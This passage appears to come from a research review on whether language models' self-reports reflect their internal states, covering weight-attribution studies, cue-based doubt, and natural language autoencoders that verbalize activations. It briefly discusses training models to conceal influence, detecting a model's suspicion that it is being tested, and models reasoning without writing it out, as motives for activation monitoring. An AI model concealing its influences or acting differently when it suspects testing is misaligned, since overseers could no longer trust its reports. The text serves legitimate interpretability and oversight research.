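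Early in training, the model's choices correlated well with the hidden weights (0.82), but its descriptions correlated only weakly with its own choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The descriptions became accurate although the model had never practiced describing anything.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, where one model in each pair described its choices accurately and the other did not. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts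 to recover the same share of the full effect.

This is the best evidence here that a self-report can come from the same parts of a model as the behavior it describes. But the setting is very simple and the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gets its description right by an unrelated route. They did not study doubt, but researchers could apply the method to memory doubt by comparing the parts of a model that control whether it abstains from a question with the parts that produce its statement about how well it remembers the answer.

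### Accurate reports without introspection

A report can be useful even if the model infers it from the text. Suppose a model warns that its recollection of a village footbridge may be wrong because few people write about such bridges. It may be reasoning as any outsider would, but if its answers are usually wrong when it gives such warnings, the warnings still help the user decide when to look something up. Zhou and colleagues take this position on CREDIT. They claim that the trained models' statements are accurate, but explicitly do not claim that the models introspect.

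If a model infers its doubt from a clue such as the subject's fame, its report will be wrong when the clue doesn't match the doubt. For example, the model may know an obscure fact well because its training data happened to repeat it, or it may have learned a popular mistake about a famous bridge. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports about an internal signal relied on other information that usually accompanied it. Training on cases where researchers had directly changed the signal reduced this dependence. Pairs from the two-factor test could serve the same purpose in training, as long as the evaluation used different facts and sources.

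How much grounding matters depends on how the report is used. Someone deciding whether to check a date needs a report that is right often enough on questions like theirs. An auditor who wants to rely on the report in new situations, or after further training, has more reason to ask what causes it. Zhou and colleagues note that someone could also use their labels for teaching disclosure to train a model to conceal influence, so a model whose reports were accurate before retraining may not report accurately afterward.

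### Translating internal activity into text

Another way to check a report is to compare it with a description of the model's hidden states written by a different system. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system at Anthropic. It starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

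share explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction / mean squared distance of hidden states from their average)

The share is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average hidden state and 1 if it makes no errors. Training both copies on summaries of the text that produced the hidden states gives a share of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't check whether the descriptions are true, and they sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens.

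The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and shifted the model's hidden states by the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

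Their most relevant experiment concerns whether the model suspects that it is being tested, which nobody can observe. The researchers collected conversations in which this suspicion should be more or less likely. The descriptions mentioned it more often in test conversations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Researchers could apply the same logic to the two-factor test by reading the hidden states just after the web page, once with the archive as the source and once with the forum post, and checking whether the descriptions mention doubt about the source more often for the forum post.

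A verbalizer's reading of the hidden state would need the same baselines as the model's own report. The verbalizer is also a language model, and it first learned to summarize text. If the hidden state encodes that the page came from an anonymous forum, the verbalizer might write that the page looks unreliable even if the model under study gives it full weight. A description of doubt should therefore also predict how far the model's answer moves toward what the page claims.

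Interest in tools that inspect a model's internal activations is growing because its answers and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools for monitoring.
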